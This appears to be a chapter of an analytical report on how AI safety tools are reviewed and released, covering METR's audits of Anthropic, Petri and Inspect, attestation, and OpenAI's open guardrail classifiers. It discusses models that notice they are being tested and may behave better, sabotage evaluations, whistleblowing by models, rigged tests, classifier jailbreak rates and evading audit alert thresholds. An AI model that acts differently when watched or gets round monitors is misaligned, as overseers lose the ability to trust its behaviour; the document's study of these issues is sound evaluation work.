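METR had worked under stricter terms until then. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked their review but did neither. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still thought the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards.

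That finding matters to anyone who has to judge a safety tool from what its developer chooses to publish. Anthropic's public *Risk Report* (2026) already described the company's monitoring at length. Its contents list shows an appendix on automated review of past activity, classifiers that block actions, and evaluations of the monitoring. A reader could have studied all of it and still come away with too favourable a view. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, but the effect on the reader is the same.

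The new terms gave METR more evidence, but it could not publish much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that nothing redacted was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

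Readers of the November assessment therefore know roughly how much they are missing, which they usually cannot learn from a developer's own report. But they cannot check METR's reasoning step by step, so they have to rely on its judgement. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that they should not rely on it much. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many of METR's staff from auditing Anthropic. He also says that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

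Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the new terms, and the ban on vetoes addresses part of his complaint. METR has also published conclusions that Anthropic might not welcome. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. But the personal ties remain, and METR still depends on Anthropic for access.

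OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Its four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

If the small company hires a reviewer, it could copy the best of these terms by giving up any veto and letting the reviewer state what was removed and whether the conclusions depend on it. Without such a statement, a buyer who sees a favourable review cannot tell whether the company suppressed an unfavourable one.

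### Public code

Once the code is public, anyone can compare it with the design and try to break it. Publication also lets people discuss a tool's faults in detail. For example, *Wirken* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an open-source gateway that limits what a hijacked agent can reach but still lets data leak through outbound traffic. Attackers can read the same code, which is one reason some developers hesitate to release it.

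Developers rarely publish everything they have. Ardur's *Public Import Discipline* (2026) explains how a project that builds software for governing AI agents turned three years of private work into a public code repository. The team sorted its private files, directory by directory, into four groups.

| Decision | Material |
|---|---|
| Publish unchanged | The Python program, the Go packages and the first version of the specifications |
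| Rewrite | The introduction, status notes and roadmap, which the team had written for its own use |
| Publish a selection | The tests that support claims in the public documentation, out of about 400, and four directories of examples |
| Keep private | Work journals, the source files of a paper, connectors to other vendors' security products, passwords and keys, and records that could identify users |

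The private list was longer than the public one. Ardur wrote this plan only after private files had turned up among the public changes for the third time, and says it should have done so before moving any files.

Outsiders can run the Python program and see what it does. They can also see where it falls short of the design, because one section of the specification lists which mandatory requirements the program enforces and which it does not. That list is very useful to a buyer, and any developer who publishes a design could write one. The tests are weaker evidence because Ardur published only those that support its public claims, so a reader cannot tell what the others would show. The team also re-recorded its demonstrations under the product's new name and kept the originals in a private archive, so outsiders cannot check the older results against them.

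Ardur then put the project through eleven rounds of hostile audit, which found one critical fault, 16 serious ones and 84 lesser ones, none of which the team had noticed. Some of the tests were rigged. The auditor confirmed one case by altering the source code, since a rigged test still passes when someone deliberately breaks the feature it covers. Nobody could do this with only a design or a list of test results. The numbers come from Ardur itself, which does not name the auditor, but anyone can repeat the exercise on the published tests.

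Public code may also depend on unpublished code. Switzerland's contact-tracing app, which grew out of DP-3T's work, was open source when it launched in June 2020. But Apple and Google had built the most sensitive part, which exchanged and matched Bluetooth signals, into their phones' operating systems. Vaudenay and his colleague Martin Vuagnoux complained that researchers could not inspect it. Google published code for its part that summer, after the app was in use. A gateway can have the same problem if it sends difficult requests to a closed classifier on the vendor's servers.

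### Matching the installed program to the code

Most customers download a finished program rather than compile it themselves, so reading the public code helps them check the program only if the two match. In 2020, attackers broke into the system that the software company SolarWinds used to build its products and added malicious code during compilation. About 18,000 customers received the infected update. Someone reading the company's source files would not have found the malicious code, because the attackers had not changed the stored copy.

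A reproducible build makes this kind of tampering visible. The developer publishes the source code, the exact versions of the tools that compile it, and the build instructions. Anyone who follows the instructions should get a file that matches the official download bit for bit. They can check the match by comparing the two files' hashes, short fingerprints that change completely if any part of a file changes. Ordinary builds often fail this comparison for harmless reasons, such as the compiler adding the date and time, so the developer has to remove those differences first.

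One careful person is enough to raise an alarm, and other customers benefit without doing the work. But matching hashes do not prove that the code is safe. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in 1984 that a compiler can secretly add a back door to the programs it compiles. Everyone who used that compiler would get the same infected file, so their hashes would match.

A customer that builds the small company's gateway from source and runs it on its own servers needs no further proof of which program it is running. If the company hosts the gateway instead, the customer does need proof, because the company could publish one program and run another.

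### Proof of which code is running

Some server chips can produce evidence about the software they run, which is called remote attestation. When the server starts, the chip computes a hash of the software and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer put in the chip. A customer's computer checks the signature, compares the hash with that of the published program, and sends data only if the hashes match. Combined with a reproducible build, this connects the public source code to the program on the server.

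In June 2024 Apple described Private Cloud Compute, a large system built on this principle. Its servers handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The system shows how a company can publish a design first and make its claims checkable later, although it is meant to protect privacy and is not a safety tool in the sense used here. The user's device encrypts each request so that only servers running approved software can read it. That software must appear in a public log that Apple can add to but cannot edit without being noticed. Apple promised to publish the software behind every entry within 90 days.

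In October 2024, after giving auditors and some researchers early access, Apple released a security guide, tools for running the server software on a Mac, and source code for certain components under a source-available licence. It offered up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. Researchers can examine the compiled programs and confirm that the log lists them, but they cannot rebuild the whole system from source. Where the source is unpublished, they have to work backwards from the compiled programs, which is slow and makes it easier to miss a subtle fault.

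Users also have to trust the hardware. Apple designs the chips and controls the certificates that authenticate them. *TEE.fail* showed in October 2025 that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract attestation keys from machines with Intel and AMD chips and use them to forge attestations. A vendor has physical access to any server in its own building, so attestation protects customers less against a dishonest vendor than against an outside hacker.

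Attestation also covers only what the chip measures. The small company's server could prove that it runs the published gateway even if an administrator had loaded a policy that allows every command. To prevent this, the company would have to include the policy in the measurement, or let customers sign their own policies and have the gateway refuse any others. Even then, the proof would not show whether an agent could reach the same systems without going through the gateway.

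Meta announced a similar design for WhatsApp in April 2025, and Google announced another that November. The same month, the start-up Confident Security released OpenPCC, an open-source system modelled on Apple's. Apple had published enough for others to imitate the idea, though it kept most of its source code private.

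## What early release brings and what it costs

A developer that publishes its code early hopes that outsiders will correct its mistakes, other organisations will adopt the tool, its methods will become a common standard, or the tool will start preventing harm sooner. But the developer takes on support work, people may rely on unfinished code, and richer rivals can use the code for free.

### Petri from launch to transfer

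Anthropic's open-source tool Petri tests AI models for behaviour such as deceiving users or helping with harmful requests. A researcher starts with a seed, a short instruction such as one describing an agent that finds evidence of fraud while summarising its employer's documents. An AI model called the auditor turns the seed into a scenario by playing the users and inventing the software tools and their outputs. It can also rewind the conversation to try a different approach. Another model, the judge, scores the transcripts so that researchers know which ones to read.

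Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025 with results for 14 models on 111 test scenarios. Models tried to report their fictional employers for wrongdoing, sometimes when the company was only putting sugar in candy. Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic called the evaluation "very provisional" because the scenarios miss many unusual cases and the auditors are limited by the abilities of current models. Sonnet 4.5 also tended to speculate about whether it was being tested, and models may behave better than usual when they suspect a test.

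The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, had a copy of Petri before the tool's launch and used it to build some of its tests of Sonnet 4.5. AISI also used Petri to check whether models working as research assistants would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-source version often produced unrealistic transcripts. Without enough guidance, the auditor invented suspiciously convenient tools, returned obviously fake results or behaved unlike a real user.

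Because Souly and colleagues had Petri's code, they could fix its fake-looking tools themselves. They studied the requests that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, sends to Anthropic's servers, and built an extension to Petri that imitates Claude Code's tools and instructions. When Sonnet 4.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it judged the extension's to be less test-like than the original's 74% of the time. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model could tell the simulations from real use with only 62% accuracy (guessing would give 50%). The sabotage scenarios still looked more like tests than real work did. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, which is weaker evidence because of this remaining difference, but would be weaker still with Petri's original tools.

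Anthropic released Petri 2.0 on 22 January 2026. *Petri 2.0* (2026) uses Souly and colleagues' distinction between two sources of a model's suspicion that it is being tested. A test may need the clues that come from the task, such as an agent's unusual authority, but a tester can remove those that come from the surroundings, such as an implausible user. Anthropic rewrote its old seeds and added a classifier that makes the auditor redo implausible messages before the tested model sees them. Together, the two changes reduced the rate at which Claude models remarked on being in a test by a median of 47.3%. As a side effect, some models overlooked the temptations to misbehave, which were surrounded by mundane material in the rewritten seeds.

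The new version added 70 seeds, for a total of 181, and Anthropic invited outsiders to contribute more. For its new results, Anthropic used auditor models from two companies and judge models from three, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did about equally well. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from outsiders, because Anthropic already had similar classifiers in its internal tools and knew from the start that Sonnet 4.5 suspected it was being tested. AISI's clearest contribution was an independent measurement of how unrealistic the public version was.

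Version 3.0 of Petri followed in May 2026. It separates the auditor from the tested model so that users can adjust each one, and it adds a link to Bloom, another Anthropic tool, which examines one chosen behaviour in depth. An add-on called Dish can run tests with a model's real system prompt and surrounding software, which AISI had tried to imitate. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic had at the same time transferred Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation tools.

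The Rundown AI, a news site, lists Petri under the MIT licence, so the transfer gave outsiders no important new right to the code. Anthropic gave up the final say over the official version. Meridian Labs can now decide which seeds and scoring rules are the defaults, which contributions to accept, and when to make changes that break other people's programs. The defaults matter because many users will never change them. Anthropic said that independence from any AI lab would make Petri's results "neutral and credible". Concern about neutrality is reasonable, since Anthropic's own tool had ranked its own model first.

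The independence is partial. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* gives sample commands that use Claude models as both auditor and judge, although users can choose other models. Petri now comes with over 170 seeds, many of which were probably adapted from Anthropic's 181. Anthropic's announcement left out who would pay for maintenance, and a non-profit that relied on money from AI companies would have a reason not to annoy them. Meridian also can't control which seeds companies run on their own models or which results they publish.

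### Inspect, ROOST and common standards

Petri runs on Inspect, a framework that AISI released as open source in May 2024. Inspect handles the routine parts of an evaluation, such as running multi-step tests, scoring them and keeping logs. AISI counts more than 240 contributors to the main program and over 200 ready-made evaluations in a companion collection. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, abandoned its own framework after trying Inspect for three months. It said Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". METR contributes code to Inspect and has built its cloud evaluation platform on it.

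These examples come from AISI's own publicity, and the number of contributors may include people who no longer take part. But Apollo and METR had to commit engineers' time to switch to Inspect or build on it, so their choices are better evidence than downloads, which take almost no effort. OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) argued that openness would build trust in Inspect by letting independent researchers review it, but Apollo switched because Inspect saved it work.

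When several organisations use one framework, they can run each other's tests and read each other's logs. The framework's maintainers gain influence over what counts as a well-built test, and anyone with a better design has to persuade users to rewrite their work. This favours a developer that publishes before users have settled on another framework. AISI tried to extend its influence on 18 June 2026 by releasing an *Engineering Playbook* on the infrastructure around Inspect. It includes methods for isolating untrusted code, recording calls to model providers and running large open models on supercomputers.

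AISI does not need to sell Inspect, so it loses no revenue by giving it away. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is in a similar position, as a non-profit that Discord, Google, OpenAI, Roblox and other backers launched in February 2025 to provide free online safety tools. It started with more than $27 million for its first four years. ROOST mostly takes over tools that companies have built and maintains them for everyone. Discord contributed Osprey, which applies rules to events as they happen and helps staff investigate abuse. ROOST also acquired the software of Cove, a start-up, and released it as Coop, a tool for human moderators. It worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight classifiers that judge content against a policy the user writes.

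There is less evidence of use for ROOST's tools than for Inspect. The social network Bluesky has adopted Osprey, which is a meaningful test because Bluesky's needs differ from Discord's. But ROOST's tools have only a few named adopters and are not yet a standard, and large platforms already have their own systems. The tools may matter most to smaller services that would otherwise have little protection.

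### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Companies can also pool their releases. In July 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop and share open tools for securing AI systems. StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* lists Microsoft, IBM and Cisco among the founding partners and says OpenAI, Google and Anthropic stayed out. The alliance had more than 120 members by 4 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The Stack reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not join because of the risk that people would turn open-weight models into weapons, and that he called for mandatory safety tests of all models.

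The Alliance wants free safety tools, and its founding statement, NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, also urges governments not to place "blanket restrictions" on advanced open models. These are separate issues, since a government could pay for free gateways and still restrict the release of powerful models. NVIDIA would gain from more open models because the companies that run them need chips. Other members rent out servers, sell security products or publish open models themselves. The companies that stayed out have the opposite interest because they sell access to closed models.

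NVIDIA's main example is a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Closed AI tools could not distinguish the defenders from attackers and refused to help with the investigation, so Hugging Face ran an open model, GLM 5.2, on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. This is a good argument for defences that no supplier can switch off during an emergency, but a weaker one for releasing safety tools early, because the defenders needed a capable model, not a gateway or test framework.

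It is also hard to tell what the Alliance has added. NVIDIA contributed NOOA, a new research framework that should make agents easier to test and trace. But the statement also lists Lightwell, IBM and Red Hat's project for fixing flaws in open-source software, which they launched in May, two months before the Alliance existed. The Alliance has invited comments on a more ambitious plan, the Shared AI Findings Exchange. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* describes how the exchange would collect confidential reports of AI incidents and near misses, warn those affected and develop shared safeguards against recurring failures. If it works, the members who help design it will influence what the rest of the industry reports.

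On 2 September, about five weeks after the launch, NVIDIA transferred the Alliance to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. In *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) says he had found it "a little troubling" that one company largely directed the group. He expects the move to make other companies more willing to contribute.

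### Support work and unfinished code

Outside correction also takes work from the developer, and AI has increased that work. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) describes the effect on several well-known projects. The developer of curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, stopped paying rewards for bug reports in January because he was getting too many worthless AI-generated ones. From the spring, the reports got better, but he received even more of them. In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called its private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, went from about nine security reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70.

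If each of those 70 messages took two hours to handle, they would fill most of one engineer's working month. The small company's gateway would attract far fewer messages at first. However, security researchers like to test security products, and a company with four engineers would notice losing half of one engineer's time. Many people who report flaws also cannot help fix them. A security executive at Chainguard, which supplies hardened open-source software, told Poireault that banks had used advanced models to find flaws they were not equipped to fix. AISI was an unusually good outside user of Petri because it built its own improvement.

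Several coalitions formed between May and July 2026 to help with such repairs, but they concentrate on software that banks and other large companies already depend on. The developers of a new safety tool would probably have to make the repairs themselves.

Releasing immature code can also cause problems for users. Anyone who took a good score from the first version of Petri as strong evidence of safety may have been misled, because a model could behave well when it suspected that the test was fake. Anthropic warned clearly about the results, but people often repeat a ranking without its warnings. Early adopters also have to keep up with changes. Programs that relied on certain internal interfaces in Petri need rewriting for version 3.0, although Meridian Labs still offers version 2.0 to those who want to wait.

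Such faults do less harm in a test framework than in a gateway. If Petri produces an unconvincing scenario, a researcher reading the transcript may notice and discard it, but the service goes down if an early gateway fails to inspect the number in a "scale" command. The company could reduce the risk by first releasing the gateway in a mode that only records what it would have blocked, then adding blocking in a later version.

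### What companies reveal and why they donate

Competing companies have long published only some of their code. In *Selective Revealing in Open Innovation Processes* (2006), the economist Joachim Henkel surveyed people who worked on embedded Linux, the versions of Linux used in devices such as routers and industrial machines. From 268 responses, he found that firms revealed an average of about half the code they had written, though the share varied widely between firms.

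Firms revealed code partly because Linux's license, the GPL, required them to share their modifications with customers once they shipped a device, though not before. They also wanted others to find bugs, develop the code further and share the cost of maintaining it, and they cared about their technical reputation. They withheld code mainly to avoid losing an advantage over competitors. Small firms tended to reveal more, apparently because they needed outside help more.

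The survey is two decades old and relies on what respondents said about their own firms. Most importantly, a router maker earns its money from routers and can give away a driver without giving away its product, while the code of a company that sells a gateway is much closer to the product itself. Henkel's results support publishing the parts that outsiders can best improve, such as connections to common workplace systems, more than publishing everything.

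Donating a project goes further, because the company also gives up control. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2024) examines 43 AI programs that companies donated to the Linux Foundation, using technical pitches from before the donations, blog posts from after them, a questionnaire and interviews. Companies shared control as a means to other ends, hoping to attract outside contributors, reduce their development costs and influence industry standards. The idea often came from individual developers, who then had to persuade their employers.

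Osborne's study explains why companies donate, but it cannot establish whether donation works because it covers a single foundation and has no comparison group of companies that kept control. Companies write pitches and blog posts to persuade, so they may present their motives too favorably in them, though the interviews offer a partial check.

Some evidence comes from PyTorch, a popular library for building AI models that Meta transferred to the Linux Foundation. Osborne cites a 2024 study by Yue and Nagle, which found no net increase in activity after the transfer. Meta contributed significantly less, chip makers contributed more, and users such as app developers and cloud providers contributed about as much as before. The chip makers had good reason to want a neutral owner, because their products sell only if PyTorch works well on them. Petri might follow the same pattern. A transfer could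 bring in contributors who distrusted Anthropic, but the total work done on the project might not increase if Anthropic's own staff move on to something else.

### Who profits from free safety tools

Open contributions may mainly benefit companies that keep their own models closed. OpenAI or Google could use the small company's gateway to control the agents they sell and, if the licence is permissive, keep their improvements private. Not having to build their own might even help them release riskier products sooner. Osborne cites research on how firms benefit from volunteers' unpaid work and how most give back too little to sustain the projects they use. A leaked Google memo urged the company to "own the ecosystem and let open source work for us".

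Closed companies do give something back. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security in general from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, a small sum for companies of their size. Petri is a better example, since a closed company paid to develop it and a government institute then used it to test that company's models.

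A developer whose aim is safety can also reply that it wanted wide use. If an AI company puts the free gateway between its agents and its customers' files, those customers are protected even if the company paid nothing. A fee might lead the company to go without a gateway or build a worse one. On this view, the richest companies are the most valuable free users, because more people are exposed to their agents.

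This reply seems right for AISI, which exists to get models tested and has public money to do it, but it is less convincing for a start-up. If a large rival adds the gateway to its own product and takes the customers, the start-up may close and leave nobody who understands the code well enough to maintain it. The rival might maintain it, but only while the gateway suits its business. The reply also holds only if wide use reduces harm. A company could install the gateway with a policy that permits almost everything and advertise it to reassure customers, even though they get little benefit from it.

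### What delay costs other people

When a developer and a buyer negotiate over unreleased code, each considers its own gains, and the people the tool would protect have no part in the talks. If a hospital's agent leaks medical records, for example, the patients suffer much of the harm, but they do not choose the hospital's gateway and cannot know that a better one exists. Economists call such harm to third parties an externality.

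A simple calculation gives an idea of its size. Suppose that N organisations would use the gateway if it were free and would otherwise have nothing comparable. Each has a probability p per month of an incident that harms outsiders, the average harm is H, and the gateway prevents a share e of incidents. A delay of T months then costs outsiders

N × p × e × H × T

In an invented example, 200 organisations that each face a 1% monthly risk of an incident would have two incidents a month on average. If the gateway prevents half of them and the average incident does $300,000 of harm, each month of delay costs outsiders $300,000, and six months cost $1.8 million. For most safety tools, nobody has good estimates of the monthly risk or the share of incidents the tool would prevent.

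Delaying a release postpones all of a tool's later growth, as well as its first months, when it has few users. If the gateway would reach 200 users a year after release and then level off, a six-month delay would mean fewer users in every month until the late version caught up. The total lost use would equal six months at the full 200 users.

Free alternatives make a delayed release less harmful. Many of the 200 organisations could install Microsoft's toolkit instead, so N should include only those that would not, or the estimate should include only the extra protection the new gateway gives. The share e can also be negative, because an organisation that trusts a faulty gateway may let its agents do things it would otherwise have forbidden. In that case, delaying the release to fix the faults prevents harm.

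That is the best reason to wait, but waiting also delays the discovery of faults. If Anthropic had held Petri back until version 3.0 was ready, other researchers would have gone without it for seven months, and AISI might not have publicly measured Petri's realism problem. The developer has to judge which faults outsiders can find safely, such as a false alarm in a test framework, and which would hurt people before anyone found them, such as a gateway that lets an agent delete patient records.

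Delaying release to bargain has no such benefit for outsiders. If the small company waits six months and sells its code for $10 million, the payment itself moves money from buyer to seller and protects nobody. It can still help later if it funds further work or encourages others to build safety tools. But the delay would be worthwhile to the patients only if they valued that prospect above six months of protection, and they have no practical way to make an offer of their own. A government or charity could make an offer on their behalf by paying the developer to release the code, much as ROOST did when it acquired Cove's software and opened it to everyone.

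## When publishing a safety tool helps attackers

If the small company publishes its gateway, an attacker who wants to hijack a customer's agent can study the code and look for requests it mishandles. Whether this justifies keeping the code private depends on what publication would reveal and how easily the developer could replace whatever was revealed.

### Secrets that are cheap to replace

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured it. Only the key has to stay secret, and users must be able to change it easily. Cryptographers still design ciphers this way because a method that thousands of people use will eventually leak. Replacing the method means rebuilding every device, while changing the key takes minutes.

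Most of the gateway can follow this principle. The company can change passwords and signing keys whenever it likes, and the rest of the program should work even if an attacker has read every line. If the gateway is safe only because nobody has noticed that it ignores badly formatted arguments, the company should fix that fault whether or not it publishes the code.

Some safety tools have no separate key that can be replaced if it leaks. A guardrail classifier uses its weights to separate permitted from prohibited text, and it always makes some mistakes that nobody knows how to eliminate completely. If the weights leak, the developer has to train new ones, which may make many of the same mistakes. If a set of secret test questions leaks, experts have to write new ones. Kerckhoffs's principle is good advice for these tools as far as it can be followed, but it doesn't make publishing them harmless.

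### Why openness might make no difference

Supporters of open source often say it is more secure because more people look for flaws, while opponents reply that attackers look too. In 2005 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that, under certain assumptions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally.

His argument starts from a model of how testing makes software more reliable. Testers first find the flaws that cause frequent failures, then gradually rarer ones. If they test a large program for t hours and its developers remove every flaw they find, the chance of a failure in the next hour is roughly

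E ≈ K/t

where K is larger for worse code. With K = 1, a program that has had 10,000 hours of testing should run for about 10,000 hours between failures. A security breach is a failure that somebody causes on purpose, so the formula also gives a rough idea of how long an attacker would have to search.

Now suppose nobody can read the source code, and each flaw takes λ times as long to find. Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for λ in mature software. If λ is 5, 10,000 hours of testing find only as many flaws as 2,000 hours would with the source open, which leaves many more flaws in the software. But attackers also search at a fifth of the speed, so they still need about 10,000 hours to find a flaw.

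The effects cancel only if the defenders can't read the code either, but the small company's engineers can. If they did all 10,000 hours of testing with the source code and kept it secret, attackers would need 50,000 hours. Anderson expects this advantage to disappear quickly in a big commercial product, because tens of thousands of outside testers soon do far more work than the employees did. At a start-up with ten customers, the engineers do most of the testing themselves, so secrecy may protect it for longer. Publishing the code would help the defence only if outsiders read it and reported what they found.

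The model also assumes that there are enough flaws for averages to be meaningful, that the flaws are independent, that people find them at random, and that developers fix them at once. Anderson describes many ways these assumptions can fail. For example, when a researcher publishes a new type of attack, people can check whether it works on open code more quickly than on a closed program, which gives attackers a head start if the repair is slow.

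Rare flaws favour attackers in open and closed programs alike. Anderson imagines a system with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one flaw and can find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, with a 0.1% chance that the attacker's flaw is among them.

Secrecy can also hide flaws for years. Banks use special processors to protect the PINs for cash machines, and for about two decades few people outside the payment industry took an interest in them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and Anderson says the technology became largely ineffective. Until then, the processors had undergone little hostile testing, which might have exposed the flaws earlier.

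### First attacks and repeated attacks

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire asked separately whether disclosure helps attackers and whether it helps defenders, which gives four cases.

| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military secrecy | Information sharing |

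Armies keep the positions of their traps secret because publishing them would mainly help the enemy. Open-source developers assume that attackers would learn little from published code that they could not find out anyway, while defenders would learn how to improve. The hardest case is information sharing where both sides learn a lot, such as a warning about a flaw that many companies have not fixed yet.

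In an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) explained why whether secrecy helps a defender often depends on how many times an attacker can try. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first trespasser, but the next one will walk around it. The defender can restore the surprise by digging new pits in unpredictable places. Trespassers may never find a hidden camera, however often they visit. Swire concluded that secrecy does little for firewalls, packaged software and encryption, which people can attack repeatedly with little effort, but can do more for surveillance.

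The security researcher Dave Aitel objected to one of Swire's examples on the Full Disclosure mailing list. He had argued that an attacker needs only one copy of any program and can run it as many times as necessary. Swire answered that this is impossible when the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker has only occasional access (exchange quoted in Aitel, 2004).

Withholding a safety tool's code protects a hosted tool more than one that customers download. If a small company sells a closed-source gateway for customers to install, an attacker who gets a copy can test it in private without limit. If the company runs the gateway only on its own servers, it can count suspicious attempts, slow them down and close the accounts behind them.

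Swire also found that disclosure helps defenders more when there are many users, the developer cannot reach only the friendly ones, and nobody can order users to install a fix. These conditions fit a free gateway well, since it may be running at hospitals and banks that the developer has never heard of and could not warn privately.

### What publication gives away

The different parts of a safety tool vary in what they reveal and how easily someone can replace them.

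| Tool | What an attacker can learn | What can change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Test runner | How it runs and scores the tests | The test cases, if they are separate from the runner |
| Audit software | Which events it can record | Alert rules, storage and access rights |
| Policy gateway | Coding mistakes and how it reads requests | The code, and each customer's private rules |
| Guardrail classifier | Where it makes mistakes, through unlimited private trials | The weights, after retraining |
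| Watermark and detector | The method, and how to remove or forge the mark if the key leaks | The key for new text, though old text keeps its old mark |
| Unpublished test questions | What the test asks and which answers score well | The questions, if experts write new ones |

Publishing a test runner such as Inspect does little harm. Petri's ready-made seed instructions are riskier to publish because an AI company could train a model to behave well on them, but researchers can write their own and keep them private.

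Audit software also loses little security when its code is published, provided that an attacker can't change the records. The rules that trigger an alert are more like Swire's hidden camera. An intruder who knows that a bank investigates any agent that reads more than 500 files an hour can avoid an investigation by reading 499. The bank can keep its rules private even if it uses an open audit program or gateway. The rules work partly like a key, since each customer has different ones and can change them without waiting for the developer.

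### OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025 OpenAI released a tool from the riskier half of the table. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two guardrail classifiers, one large and one small, that anyone can download and modify under the Apache 2.0 licence. They take a policy written by the user and a piece of content, and give a decision with their reasoning. Older classifiers learn a fixed policy from thousands of labelled examples and need retraining when it changes. A game forum could use the new ones to find posts about cheating, and could change its definition of cheating without retraining them.

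OpenAI published the weights, some documentation and a technical report. It did not release Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which it based the released classifiers, or the smaller, faster classifiers that choose which content Safety Reasoner examines. OpenAI uses these together in products such as ChatGPT and the video generator Sora 2, and in some recent launches safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing power. Outsiders got one component of that system and have to build the rest themselves.

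The released component is somewhat weaker than Safety Reasoner, the one OpenAI kept. In the hardest test in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), each model received several policies at once and had to be right about all of them for its answer to count as correct. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, the large released model 46.3% and the small one 43.6%. On two older and easier tests, the released models scored slightly above Safety Reasoner or within two percentage points of it.

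Less encouragingly, the report also shows that the classifiers were easier than the general models OpenAI made them from to trick into producing a forbidden phrase. The large classifier resisted 80.7% of the time, compared with 91.2% for its general model, and the small one resisted 64.2% of the time, compared with 79.3%. OpenAI does not know why, and says the result matters less because people should not use the classifiers as chatbots. But some of the hostile text a classifier reads will contain instructions meant to mislead it. The test did not directly measure how well the classifiers resist such instructions, so companies that rely on the classifiers should test this themselves.

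A week after the release, *OpenAI's new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025) reported in Fortune that some experts thought it could give users a false sense of security. David Krueger, who works on AI safety at the Mila research institute, said it would help attackers as well as defenders. With the weights, an attacker can use software to privately try vast numbers of prompts until some get through. Prompts that defeat an open model sometimes work on closed ones too, so companies that don't use the free classifiers might also be harmed.

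Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute replied that sharing defences may hurt in the short term but makes them stronger in the end. He thought OpenAI probably considered the risk to its own products low, because it has other safeguards and people who keep testing them. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said that determined attackers would succeed anyway. His group had stumbled on a method that got past the safeguards of all the major developers about 95% of the time. Open classifiers would still stop less determined people.

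Trager's argument is persuasive for the release in 2025, when keeping a classifier closed evidently did not stop skilled attackers, but it would be weaker for a closed classifier that did stop them. Mavroudis's argument depends on someone fixing the classifiers and on users installing the fixes. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* praises the release as a shared resource that nobody can withdraw. That permanence protects small platforms from losing a tool they depend on, but it means OpenAI cannot recall a flawed version. Nobody in Nolan's article pointed to an attack that the release had made possible, so the disagreement was about what might happen.

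Users can reduce the risk by keeping their written policies private, training their copy of the tool further on their own examples, and adding a second check after it. The public version that an attacker practises on would then differ slightly from the system they are trying to get past.

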